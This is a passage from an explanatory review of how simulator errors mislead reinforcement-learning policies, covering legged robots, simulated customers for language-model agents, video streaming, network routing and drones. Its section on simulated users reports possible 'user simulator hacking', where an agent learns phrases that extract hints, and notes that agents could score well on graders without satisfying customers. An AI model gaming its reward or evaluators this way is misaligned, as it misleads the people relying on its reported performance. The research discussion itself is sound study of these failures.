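The same failing policies looked safe inside the rebuilt copies, where at most 0.2 per cent of simulated episodes ended in a fall. When Singh also fed these copies the actual lead-up to falls in the physics model, they predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in 0 to 12 per cent of cases.

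Missing falls cannot be the whole explanation, because the released copy also missed all eight falls Singh tested it on. Its policy stayed much closer to the recorded data, where missing falls matters less. The developers trained the released copy on other data, which they did not publish. They report using 6 million state changes, while Singh's main training set had about 8,000.

Singh calls the result model exploitation. The evidence fits, because the policies moved far from the data into states where the simulator failed to predict their falls. But Singh does not isolate a particular movement that earned false reward, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. A second cause was that the recording covered few of the speeds and turning rates at which the robot was trained to walk. Only 12.8 per cent of the training commands were close to any in the recording, so even a policy that exploited no errors would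 have had to learn most of its walking from the simulator's extrapolations.

The rebuilt copies also predicted more reward than the released one, between 3.8 and 5.1 compared with 2.1. These figures are not fully comparable, because the released copy contains five predictors and subtracts a penalty from the reward when they disagree, while the rebuilt copies had no such penalty. When Singh built a version with five predictors from the same recording, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

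In the main study, Singh trained two policies in the released copy of the simulator and two in each of eight compressed versions. The two policies from the released copy fell in 37 per cent of episodes, partly because a 2017 laptop allowed only a short training run. The policies from the two most damaged versions stood still and never fell. On the reward used in training, standing still beat the average policy from five of the other seven simulators. Standing still is a very simple rule, but its high reward is weak evidence for simple rules, because the robot was supposed to walk and the reward gave too much credit for staying upright. Singh then introduced a score that gives almost no credit for standing still.

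### More accurate simulators, worse policies

The audit also shows how a standard accuracy test can favour the wrong simulator. Singh compared networks trained to predict one step at a time with networks trained to predict eight steps in a row from their own output. The table gives the error of the first kind divided by the error of the second:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
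| Relative error | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

The first kind would do better in a test of predictions one step ahead, but policy training used runs of 100 steps, and at that length its error was 2.6 times the second kind's.

In the first kind of network, a small error grows at a rate of 0.61 per second, so it more than triples over a two-second run. In the second kind, it shrinks at a rate of 0.43 per second and loses more than half its size over the same run. A network trained from true states never gets inputs that contain its own errors, so it does not learn to recover from them.

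Even accuracy over longer runs did not guarantee a good policy. Singh generated 6 million state changes in the physics model, including runs by policies that often fell, and trained new simulators on them. One of these predicted held-out data better than the released copy at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when Singh ran the developers' policy in it, the simulated robot fell in 39 per cent of episodes, compared with none in the released copy.

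A policy trained in a similar simulator learned to end each episode after one step. The fault was in the reward, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. Singh also found two design mistakes in these simulators, one of which was too little training, so their failure does not show that more data is useless.

In the last experiment, Singh made 18 new copies by training the released one a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the physics model better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them, including the three with the lowest one-step error, gave policies that mostly failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 small adjustments to the network were enough to cause this failure.

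Singh does not know why. The statistical tests planned in advance did not settle whether any measure of accuracy predicts good walking. Running the developers' policy inside each copy was a better predictor, but that test may only measure how much a copy differs from the original simulator.

The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, with no hardware tests. It is strong evidence that low prediction error does not make a simulator safe to train in, but it does not show that the developers' method fails with the data they had. They report moving policies from a later version to a real robot.

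### Habits that depend on staying on course

A policy can also learn something false in a simulator that contains no errors. A policy that always acts the same way creates regularities in what it observes, and it may learn to rely on them. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

One example is a T-shaped maze with a green goal at one end of the crossbar and a purple goal at the other. At the start, a signal shows which goal is correct. The agent can remember the signal. It earns 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one and loses 0.1 for every step.

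A well-trained agent takes one path after a green signal and a different path after a purple one. From then on, its location reveals what the signal was, so it can forget the signal and still always choose correctly. Location alone is enough to predict the reward under the trained policy, but predicting it under random movement requires the signal as well.

Suau and colleagues then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. The agents' average score dropped because an agent that had received a green signal slid onto the purple path and went to the purple goal. Every part of the new route was also possible in the original maze. The agents could have reached the correct goal by remembering the signal, but they had not needed to remember it during training.

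This makes an otherwise harmless simulator error damaging. If the simulator leaves out the ice, no policy can exploit the omission to gain reward. But without slips, ignoring the signal never lowers the reward in simulation, so the habit goes unnoticed until the first real slip. Suau and colleagues list earlier reports of similar shortcuts, in which agents chose actions based on a timer, their own posture or their recent moves instead of the situation around them.

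A policy can also adapt too closely to a simulator that has too little variety. A simulator's randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same starting conditions. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. For simple tasks, five or ten training seeds were enough. When a simulated arm had to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes, even policies trained on 100 seeds did worse on new seeds than on the training seeds. With a single training seed, the score on new seeds rose a little and then fell as training went on. The physics was the same throughout, so the policy had adapted to one arrangement of the boxes.

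### Simulated customers

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model talks to a user and operates tools, such as an airline's booking database. Recruiting real customers is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to play the customer. This second model is the simulator, and it is wrong wherever it behaves differently from people. A separate grader scores the result, and its mistakes are errors in the reward rather than in the simulator.

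In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people on 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The customer was played by 451 people and 31 language models, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 per cent with the easiest.

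The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people left things out and had to be asked. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of those from the model GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had built to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism. The people in the study were playing a role, so real customers may behave differently.

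Simulated customers can make a task harder or easier than real people do. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) picked 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, spread evenly by how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With Americans as the customers, the agent succeeded 31 per cent of the time on tasks where it had failed all five attempts, and only 39 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

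Part of the first difference is probably chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent produces five failures in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60 to 39 per cent, though each level contained only three tasks. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (51 per cent) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39 per cent), so no single simulated customer could match both groups.

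These two studies show that the simulators are wrong, often in the agent's favour. Neither study trained an agent, so they can't show whether training exploits the errors.

### Training with simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants with two different simulated users, keeping the starting assistant, training method and graders the same. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model after further training on what people had written in real conversations with chatbots. Afterwards, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

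| Test | Starting assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user based on real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the user based on real conversations | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Comparisons won against the starting assistant, judged by people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the simulated score by 20 points, but people noticed no improvement. Suh and colleagues suggest that the assistant had adapted to a narrow set of behaviours specific to its simulator.

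The top row of the table is evidence against exploitation in the strict sense. If the assistant had learned tricks that worked only on the role-playing user, it should have scored higher with that user than an assistant that had not trained with it, but the two scored almost the same. A better explanation is that the role-playing user never gave the assistant practice with vague or difficult replies. This fits the finding that when Suh and colleagues tested both kinds of assistant with the more realistic user, the gap between them widened as conversations grew longer. On a separate set of real requests, training with the realistic user helped most in creative writing and made no clear difference in mathematics or programming, where the user's replies matter less.

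The closest thing to exploitation appears in *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trained customer-service agents with a simulated customer at two temperatures, much as Ha and Schmidhuber had done with their simulated monsters. With the more predictable customer, the training reward rose faster and further, but performance on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, deteriorated. Performance did not deteriorate with the more varied customer. The training reward came from checking the final contents of a database, so the cause is unlikely to be a grader swayed by the agent's wording.

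Zeng and colleagues call this "user simulator hacking" and suggest that an agent can learn phrases that get extra hints from the simulated customer. Too little variety could produce the same pattern even if the agent learned no such phrases, as it did with the ball-throwing arm. The benchmark also used simulated customers, so the result does not show how either agent would do with people.

There is little evidence that language-model agents exploit simulated users, although warnings that they might are more common. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), for example, warns that an agent could earn reward from simulated users who agree with its mistakes. A convincing demonstration would identify a particular behaviour that earns reward from the simulated user and show that it fails with people.

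More realistic simulated users seem to help, though the evidence again comes mostly from simulation. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user built to show 13 patterns of human behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 when tested on each of the nine other simulated users. But making training harder is not always enough. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), some simulated users withhold facts that the agent needs to complete the task. The researchers tried several ways of introducing such users during training, but none produced agents that served them better than agents trained only with users who stated everything.

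### Simulated tools

A language model can also simulate the tools that an agent uses. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) train agents this way without building a real environment.

A simulated tool can be unreliable in ways that a real one is not. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that a simulated tool may give two different answers to the same request, and addresses this by storing earlier answers for the tool to refer to. Simulated tools can also misreport failures. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from the office application Lark with 50 recordings of the real ones, half of them failed requests. A basic simulator returned generic error messages where the real server returns specific codes. An agent trained only on the generic messages does not learn what the real codes mean.

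This kind of training data often lacks examples of failure. Zeng and colleagues note that developers often start from a successful series of tool calls and invent a customer request to fit it. The resulting data contains few refused payments or broken rules, just as the ANYmal recording contained no falls.

Many other errors do no harm. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that a simulated weather service can report the wrong temperature for Seattle and still teach an agent to choose the right tool, send the right city and date, and read the reply. It cites ZeroSearch, which trained search agents with a simulated search engine. When a 7-billion-parameter model simulated the search engine, the agents did about as well as agents trained with real search, and with a 14-billion-parameter model they did better. This fits the earlier point that an error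 matters only if it changes which action is best, as a missing error message may.

### Errors in the grader

The grader can be wrong even when the customer is a real person. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had done what they wanted, and compared their answers with the verdicts of τ-bench's automatic grader, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. Of the conversations that the grader failed, participants considered 71 per cent successful. Of those it passed, they considered 33 per cent unsuccessful or only partly successful.

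Customer satisfaction is also an unreliable measure, since an agent can please someone by granting a refund that company policy forbids. Language models are no more reliable as graders. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had talked to it did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to score well without satisfying the customer.

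## Where have learned controllers lost to simple rules in real use, and where have they won?

Learned controllers have lost to simple rules in video streaming and in some tests on computer networks, and one has beaten a hand-written rule at keeping balloons in place. Tests in the real system provide the most convincing evidence. Testing in a second simulator can show that a controller relied on peculiarities of the first, although the second has errors of its own. Testing a controller in the simulator used to train it can't show whether that simulator matches the real system.

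### A randomised trial of video streaming

Researchers at Stanford University built Puffer, a free website that streams live American television, to compare streaming algorithms on real viewers. Puffer sends video in chunks about two seconds long, and for each chunk the algorithm chooses one of several versions, from heavily compressed to nearly full quality. A less compressed chunk looks better but takes longer to arrive. Playback stalls if the buffer, the viewer's store of downloaded video, runs out.

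Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, compared five algorithms over about eight months of 2019. They assigned each visit to an algorithm at random, without telling the viewer which, and analysed 637,189 streams containing 13.1 years of video. Quality in the table measures how closely the compressed picture resembles the original.

| Algorithm | How it chooses the next chunk | Time stalled | Picture quality |
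|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Hand-written rule: the fuller the buffer, the larger the chunk it allows | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC | Estimates the connection's speed from recent chunks and plans several chunks ahead | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC | A more cautious version of MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Plans as MPC does, but with a neural network trained on Puffer's records to predict delivery times | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

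Pensieve did not beat the simple rule, BBA. Its video quality was 0.3 decibels lower, and its small advantage in stalling was within the margin of error, which was plus or minus 13 to 21 per cent depending on the algorithm. Only Fugu beat BBA on both measures, cutting stalling from about 6.8 seconds per hour to 4.7.

This comparison is much cleaner than AT&T's change of routing method. All five algorithms ran on Puffer's server and responded to current conditions, so differences in where decisions were made or in the use of old forecasts cannot explain the result. However, Pensieve received only the average bitrate of each version (the amount of data per second), while the other four received the picture quality of every chunk. Its training also rewarded bitrate instead of picture quality. But BBA delivered a higher bitrate than Pensieve as well, so Pensieve's different goal cannot be the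 whole explanation.

Yan and colleagues think Pensieve could still work well where similar recorded videos play over familiar networks, which is closer to how its designers tested it.

### Why the test network was misleading

Before running an algorithm on real viewers, researchers often test it on an emulated network, in which real streaming software sends data over an artificial connection. Yan and colleagues built one that replayed connection speeds recorded by the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator. Pensieve stalled the least in this test, and the algorithms ranked differently overall than they did on Puffer.

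Two further trials help to explain the difference. In one, the researchers trained Fugu's predictor on data from the emulated network and then ran it on Puffer. Fugu had been the best algorithm, but with only its training data changed and the same planner and goal, it did worse than every other algorithm.

In the other trial, the researchers retrained Pensieve on connection speeds recorded on Puffer. Over a month in early 2020, with 3.8 years of video in total, the retrained version did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

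Retraining should have removed most of Pensieve's disadvantage if unrepresentative speeds had been the only fault in its simulator. Replaying recorded speeds also introduces an error that better recordings cannot correct, because the recorded speeds stay the same whatever the algorithm sends. On a real connection, the speed depends partly on the size of the chunk and on other traffic that the recording leaves out. Pensieve's lack of picture-quality data may also account for some of the remaining gap, and the trial did not separate its effect from that of the replay error.

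### Learning to predict instead of learning to decide

Fugu limits machine learning to one question, which is how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. An ordinary planning calculation then makes the decision. It gives each possible chunk the score

quality − |change in quality from the last chunk| − 100 × seconds of stalling,

and looks for the sequence of five chunks with the highest expected total. It sends the first of them and then plans again.

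The predictor gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of delivery time instead of a single estimate. Suppose the last chunk had a quality of 15 and the next comes in versions of quality 16 and 14. The better version has a 10 per cent chance of causing a half-second stall. Its expected score is 16 − 1 − 0.1 × 50 = 10, while the other version scores 14 − 1 = 13, so the planner chooses the lower-quality version. If the predictor gave only the most likely time, the planner would score the better version at 15 and send it. When Yan and colleagues tried such a predictor on Puffer, playback stalled five times as much as with the full version. Replacing the neural network with a linear formula made playback stall 2.5 times as much. Fugu's advantage over the simple rule therefore depended on a fairly elaborate model as well as on real data.

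Training a policy such as Pensieve on live viewers would be much harder. Reinforcement learning depends on detecting whether a small change in behaviour improves the reward, which is difficult when only 4 per cent of streams had any stalls. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to distinguish reliably between two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15 per cent. A predictor learns faster because each prediction can be compared with the actual delivery time a few seconds later. Two years of video provide more than 30 million such comparisons, one for each chunk.

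More live data did not always help. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day but could not show that this beat versions trained months earlier. In *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) followed the comparison for almost 900 days. Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17 per cent and reduced stalling by about 4 per cent on average, but in some months the retrained version stalled twice as much as the version that was never retrained.

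Dietmüller and colleagues' explanation is that a random sample of Puffer's data consists mostly of similar, ordinary sessions and contains few examples of the unusual conditions that cause stalls. Doubling the sample hardly helped, and training on the examples that the predictor got most wrong made it worse on ordinary sessions. They therefore built Memento, which groups similar examples and discards mainly from the most crowded groups, so that rare conditions stay in the training data. It retrains the predictor only when the stored examples cover noticeably more conditions than before.

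In nine months of streaming to real viewers on Puffer, Memento retrained its predictor seven times and stalled 14 per cent less than the version that was never retrained, while picture quality fell by 0.13 per cent. This suggests that the range of conditions in the training data matters more than how recent the data is.

### Congestion control on networks the designer did not expect

Computers that share an internet link must each decide how fast to send data. Sending too fast causes data to queue up or get lost, and sending too slowly wastes capacity. Computers usually set their rate with a hand-written adaptive rule. Cubic, the default in Linux, raises the sending rate until it detects a loss and then cuts back.

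In 2014, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, measured what happens when a computer designs such a rule for the wrong network. They used Remy, a program that tries out rules in a simulator and gradually refines the best one. Remy's rules look at four signals, such as the recent gaps between acknowledgements from the receiver, and set how much data may be in transit and how quickly to send it. Remy searches for the rule with the highest total of

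log(throughput) − δ × log(delay)

over all senders, where throughput is the data delivered per second and δ sets the importance of delay. One search typically took five days on a machine with 80 processor cores.

The researchers then tested Remy's rules in ns-2, a separate network simulator, so these results are not from real use. Cubic and Remy's rules both run on the sending computer and respond to current conditions, so they differ mainly in how they were designed.

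| What the training simulator assumed | Test network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One congested link | Two congested links | 17% less throughput than a rule designed for two links |
| A round trip of exactly 150 milliseconds | Round trips below 50 milliseconds | Much worse |
| One or two senders | 100 senders | Long queues or repeated losses |
| All other senders use the same rule | A competitor uses traditional congestion control | Less than a fair share of the link |

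Leaving an entire congested link out of the simulator, a structural error, did little harm. The rule designed for one link still achieved 7.2 times Cubic's average throughput. Wrong assumptions about the other senders did far more harm. With few senders, a good rule takes spare capacity quickly, but if 100 senders all do this, they will overload the link.

In the last row of the table, the simple rule beat a learned rule in direct competition. The learned rule had trained only alongside copies of itself, which backed off early enough to keep queues short. A traditional sender keeps increasing its sending rate until data is lost, so it took most of the capacity that the learned rule gave up. A second learned rule, trained alongside a traditional sender half the time, got 36 per cent more throughput than the first in this competition, with 37 per cent less queueing delay. But when no traditional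 sender was present, its queueing delay was more than double that of the first.

A little variety in training sometimes helped a great deal. A rule trained on round trips of 145 to 155 milliseconds, instead of exactly 150, worked well from 1 to 300 milliseconds. A rule trained on link speeds from 1 to 1,000 megabits per second came within 3 per cent of the throughput of a rule trained only on a narrower range, when both were tested on that narrower range, but its queueing delay was 46 per cent higher.

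Cubic was far behind the best learned rules in most of these tests, so those rules could lose a lot of performance to a moderately wrong simulator and still beat it. Yan and colleagues note that Remy's rules did well in simulation but gave inconsistent results on real networks.

### Packet routing trained on smooth traffic

Internet routers forward data in small packets. Simulating every packet is slow, so researchers often use a fluid model, which treats traffic as steady flows through pipes. *Learning Sub-Second Routing Optimization in Computer Networks requires Packet-Level Dynamics* (Boltres, Freymuth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy trained in a fluid model would still work in a packet-level simulator.

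The policy, MAGNNETO, looks at the latest traffic and adjusts a weight on each link, and packets then take the path with the lowest total weight. The baseline was EIGRP, a widely used protocol that calculates the weights from each link's data rate and delay and ignores traffic altogether. The researchers also trained a policy of their own, M-Slim, in the packet-level simulator. The table shows how much data each learned policy delivered compared with EIGRP:

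| Network size | Traffic | MAGNNETO | M-Slim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 routers | Medium, mixed | −5.6% | −0.4% |
| 6–10 routers | Heavy, all TCP | −4.5% | +3.3% |
| 26–50 routers | Medium, mixed | −3.6% | +3.2% |
| 26–50 routers | Heavy, all TCP | −3.6% | +4.0% |

MAGNNETO lost to a rule that used less information, whereas at AT&T the method with fresher information did better. MAGNNETO had the latest traffic figures, but it had learned how to respond to them in a fluid model that assumes routes don't affect the amount of traffic. Routes do affect it under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, because TCP makes senders speed up until packets go missing and then slow down.

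The fluid model may not be the only cause of these results. M-Slim and MAGNNETO also use different neural networks, and M-Slim sets the link weights in one step while MAGNNETO adjusts them over many. M-Slim had the further advantage of being tested in the simulator it was trained in. For both learned policies, Boltres and colleagues report only the better half of the training runs, to exclude runs that failed to settle. This makes M-Slim's gains look larger than an engineer with a single training run should expect, but it strengthens the finding about MAGNNETO, which lost even with its worst runs removed.

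Under light traffic that included TCP, M-Slim delivered over 2 per cent less data than EIGRP. There was little congestion to avoid, so the fixed shortest paths were already good and changing them brought no benefit.

Bhavanasi, Pappone and Esposito write in *Dealing with Changes* that the need to retrain after any change in a network's layout has mostly kept learned routing out of real networks. MAGNNETO and M-Slim use graph neural networks, which take the layout as an input and so can handle new layouts. When Boltres and colleagues made links fail at random, M-Slim still beat EIGRP by 1.2 to 2.8 per cent without retraining. MAGNNETO trailed EIGRP by about 4 per cent, much as it had before the failures, so changes in layout were not its main problem.

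### A learned rule that keeps adapting

A learned controller need not come from a simulator or run on a central computer. In Q-routing, which Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, described in 1993, every node in a network learns for itself from the packets it forwards. Each node x stores an estimate Q(d, y) of how long a packet will take to reach destination d if x sends it to its neighbour y. The steps are:

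1. The node sends the packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate.
2. That neighbour replies at once with t, its own lowest estimate for the rest of the journey.
3. The node adds q, the time the packet waited in its queue, and s, the time it took to cross the link.
4. The node moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new total:

new Q = old Q + η × (q + s + t − old Q).

The learning rate η was usually 0.5. Suppose a node's old estimate was 10, the packet waited for 3 units of time, crossing the link took 1, and the neighbour replied with an estimate of 8. The new total is 12, so the node's estimate rises halfway, to 11. If congestion keeps raising the estimate, the node will eventually switch to another neighbour. No node needs a map of the network or a forecast of the traffic.

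Boyan and Littman compared Q-routing with precomputed shortest paths in a simulated network of 36 nodes. Under light load, the two performed almost equally well after Q-routing's initial learning period. Under heavy load, the shortest paths sent too many packets through two central nodes and delivery times rose sharply, while Q-routing learned to send some packets along longer routes. Q-routing also adjusted quickly when the researchers cut links or changed where the traffic was going.

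When a heavy load became light again in the simulation, Q-routing adapted slowly and never fully returned to the shortest paths. A node updates only its estimate for the neighbour it uses, so after learning to avoid a congested route, it may never detect that the congestion has gone. British Telecom's routing rule avoids this problem by picking a new detour at random after each failure.

Boyan and Littman tried to correct the fault by having each node ask all its neighbours for their estimates before every decision. This removed the inefficiency at light loads. At heavy loads, the new version beat shortest-path routing but did worse than the original, because traffic kept swinging between two bottlenecks as nodes reacted to the same information.

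Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025), in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, which dates from about 2001 but was posted later, point out another limit of Q-routing. At any moment, it sends all packets for a destination to one neighbour, even when splitting them would be better. In their example, two packets leave a node at each step. A fast link takes 1 unit of time but can carry only one packet, and a slow link takes 6 and can carry both. If each lost packet adds a penalty of 21, the total travel time and penalty per step is 22 when both packets always take the fast link and 12 when both always take the slow one. It averages 10.75 when each packet takes the fast link with a probability of one quarter. Their proposed method learned this probability by trial and error.

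Q-routing learns in the network it controls, so its early mistakes affect real packets. The comparison with shortest paths is weak evidence about whether learning beats a good hand-written rule, because those paths ignored traffic.

### Stock control and traffic lights

Most published comparisons in inventory and traffic signal control use the same simulator to train and test the policy. They can show whether learning finds good policies, but not whether those policies still perform well when the simulator is inaccurate.

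Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues trained policies for three standard inventory problems, including one in which customers leave if an item is out of stock (*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?*, 2022). The learned policies matched the best existing rules of thumb. Since learning had no clear advantage over simple rules even with an accurate model, a modest error in the model could make it do worse than they do.

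Max pressure, a relative of the MaxWeight rule for queues, is a strong simple rule for traffic lights. It gives the green light to the movements whose queues before the junction most exceed those after it. *Expression Might Be Enough* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) improved this rule by also counting vehicles still moving towards the junction. In simulation, the improved rule beat earlier learned controllers, but learned controllers given the same information did better still, so the rule's advantage had come from the information it used.

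### Balloons, drones and other wins

The best real-world evidence that a learned policy can beat a hand-written rule comes from Loon, a company that used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. Each balloon had to stay within 50 kilometres of a point on the ground. It had no engine to push it sideways, so it rose or sank to find a wind blowing in a useful direction.

Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy in a simulator based on historical wind records. They added random variations to the winds so that the training covered many plausible versions of each day. They compared the policy with StationSeeker, the hand-designed controller Loon was already using. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean, balloons with the learned policy stayed within range 79 per cent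 of the time, compared with 72 per cent for StationSeeker.

Both controllers set height using current wind estimates, so the main difference was again that one was learned and the other was written by hand. The hand-written one was also a serious baseline that the company had used in normal operation.

The win in drone racing is more spectacular, though less relevant as a comparison. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies itself through a course of gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and recorded the fastest time.

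The researchers first trained the policy in a simulator. They then flew the drone on the real course, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further. This corrected the simulator in the states the policy visited. The loop described in the previous section never makes that correction.

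Swift raced against people, who reacted more slowly and had no motion sensors, so the races do not show how a simple rule would have done. Swift's success was also narrow because, unlike human pilots, it had not learned to recover from a crash.

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing*, compared reinforcement learning with optimal control for drone racing. Optimal control calculates the fastest path in advance and then steers the drone along it. The learned policy was faster in simulation and on a real drone. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning optimising progress through the gates directly, whereas optimal control had to follow a planned path even when the drone did not behave as the model predicted. Both controllers were optimised, so the comparison is evidence about how to optimise and does not test simple rules.

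Large commercial tests have found smaller gains. Facebook tried an algorithm similar to Pensieve on its own video traffic. An early version of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) reports that bitrate rose by 1.6 per cent and that the test detected no change in stalling, even with 30 million streams. A gain of this size can be valuable to a company that streams so much video, but it is far below the 12 to 25 per cent improvement that Pensieve's designers reported.

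The more recent *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 100 cars with learned speed controllers joined rush-hour traffic on a motorway near Nashville. The researchers had trained the controllers to damp stop-and-go waves, using a simulator built from recordings of that motorway. They found a trend towards lower fuel use near the controlled cars. This shows that learned controllers can work outside their simulator, but the test did not compare them with a simple rule under the same conditions.

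### What separates the wins from the losses

Feedback alone does not explain the pattern, because nearly all of these controllers responded to current measurements. Pensieve and MAGNNETO had live information and still lost. A more useful distinction is whether the simulator got right how the rest of the system would respond to the controller:

| Controller | What the simulator assumed | What really happens |
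|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Connection speed does not depend on what the algorithm sends | Speed varies with chunk size |
| MAGNNETO | The amount of traffic does not depend on the route | Senders speed up or slow down |
| Remy's rule, trained with copies of itself | Other senders back off early | Traditional senders push on |
| Loon's balloon policy | The wind does not depend on the balloon | The wind does not depend on the balloon |

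Replaying recordings is reasonable for the wind, which blows the same whatever the balloon does. It is riskier for an internet connection, where the controller's own traffic can change the conditions. The planner in the earlier telephone example made the same kind of mistake, assuming that links would stay as free as they had been without detours, and lost calls by adding them. But this pattern rests on a handful of cases, and Remy's success despite a link missing from its simulator shows that some structural errors are harmless.

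Training under varied conditions helped the balloons and some of Remy's rules, but it works only if those conditions include the one that causes trouble. Training on a wide range of link speeds would not have prepared Remy's rule for a traditional competitor, since the simulator contained none.

Real data helped most when it came from the states the controller would visit, as it did for Fugu and Swift. Retraining Pensieve on recordings from the right network improved its policy, but the simulator replaying them still could not respond to what the policy did.

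How much a learned controller's win means depends on how good the simple rule was. BBA and StationSeeker were good rules suited to their tasks, so a win over either means a lot. EIGRP and the shortest-path routing in the Q-routing study did not account for traffic. A learned policy that beats them under heavy load may have won only because it used traffic information, and a simple rule that also used it might have done as well.

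Published cases are not a fair sample of all attempts. Researchers are more likely to write up a learned controller that beat its baseline, and companies seldom announce trials they abandoned. Failures can also be over-represented, because the failure of a well-known method attracts attention and companies may keep a successful controller secret. Yan et al. and Boltres et al. each introduced a new method alongside their evidence that an older one did badly.

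Chance can also inflate published gains. Earlier streaming papers claimed improvements of about 3 to 25 per cent, based on recorded speeds or on real tests lasting hours or days. On Puffer, even a year of video per algorithm was too little to confirm a 20 per cent difference in stalling. If several groups run short tests and only the best results appear in print, the published gains will be too high on average, for the same reason that the winning policy's simulated score is too high. Puffer's operators reduced this risk by publishing its data every week, whichever algorithm was ahead.

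## What can be done in training, and what does it cost?

The obvious remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Where that is too expensive, engineers can train a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors, let the policy adjust during use, or feed results from the real system back into training.

### Measuring the real system

In system identification, engineers record how the real system behaves and choose the simulator parameters that best reproduce the recordings. They usually pick the parameters θ that minimise

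Σ ‖s(t+1) − f(s(t), a(t); θ)‖²,

where s is the recorded state, a is the action and f is the simulator's prediction of the next state. This corrects parameter errors but not structural ones.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, write that repeated rounds of measuring, training and comparing have let teams push robots to their mechanical and electrical limits. For a humanoid robot, engineers doing this have to determine rotor inertia, joint friction, control delays and the distribution of mass, among other things. Values fitted for one simulator may not suit another, because simulators differ in how they solve the equations. Once a team has validated one simulator, switching often costs too much, a problem the paper calls simulator lock-in.

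Learning can also be harder in an accurate simulator. Reinforcement learning explores by varying actions at random. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its joints need about 16 times the stiffness to hold their positions against gravity, but its motors supply only about 8 times the torque. Random variations then reach the torque limits sooner, so the policy learns less from each trial.

For the Apollo humanoid, Morgenstein and colleagues first trained a policy in an idealised simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits, along with a network that predicts the robot's next pose. They then trained a second policy to reproduce those poses in an accurate simulator, and this policy ran on the robot without further training. The paper shows that this method can work, but it doesn't show that the method works better than the usual one, because it gives no success rates.

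A detailed simulator can still leave out an important factor. In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, Antonova and Cruciani (2017) trained a policy for a Baxter robot to turn a tool, held between two fingers, to a chosen angle. The robot swings its arm to rotate the tool and changes its grip to control the friction. Baxter is a fairly cheap robot whose design sacrifices some speed and precision for safety, so its arm responds late and unevenly.

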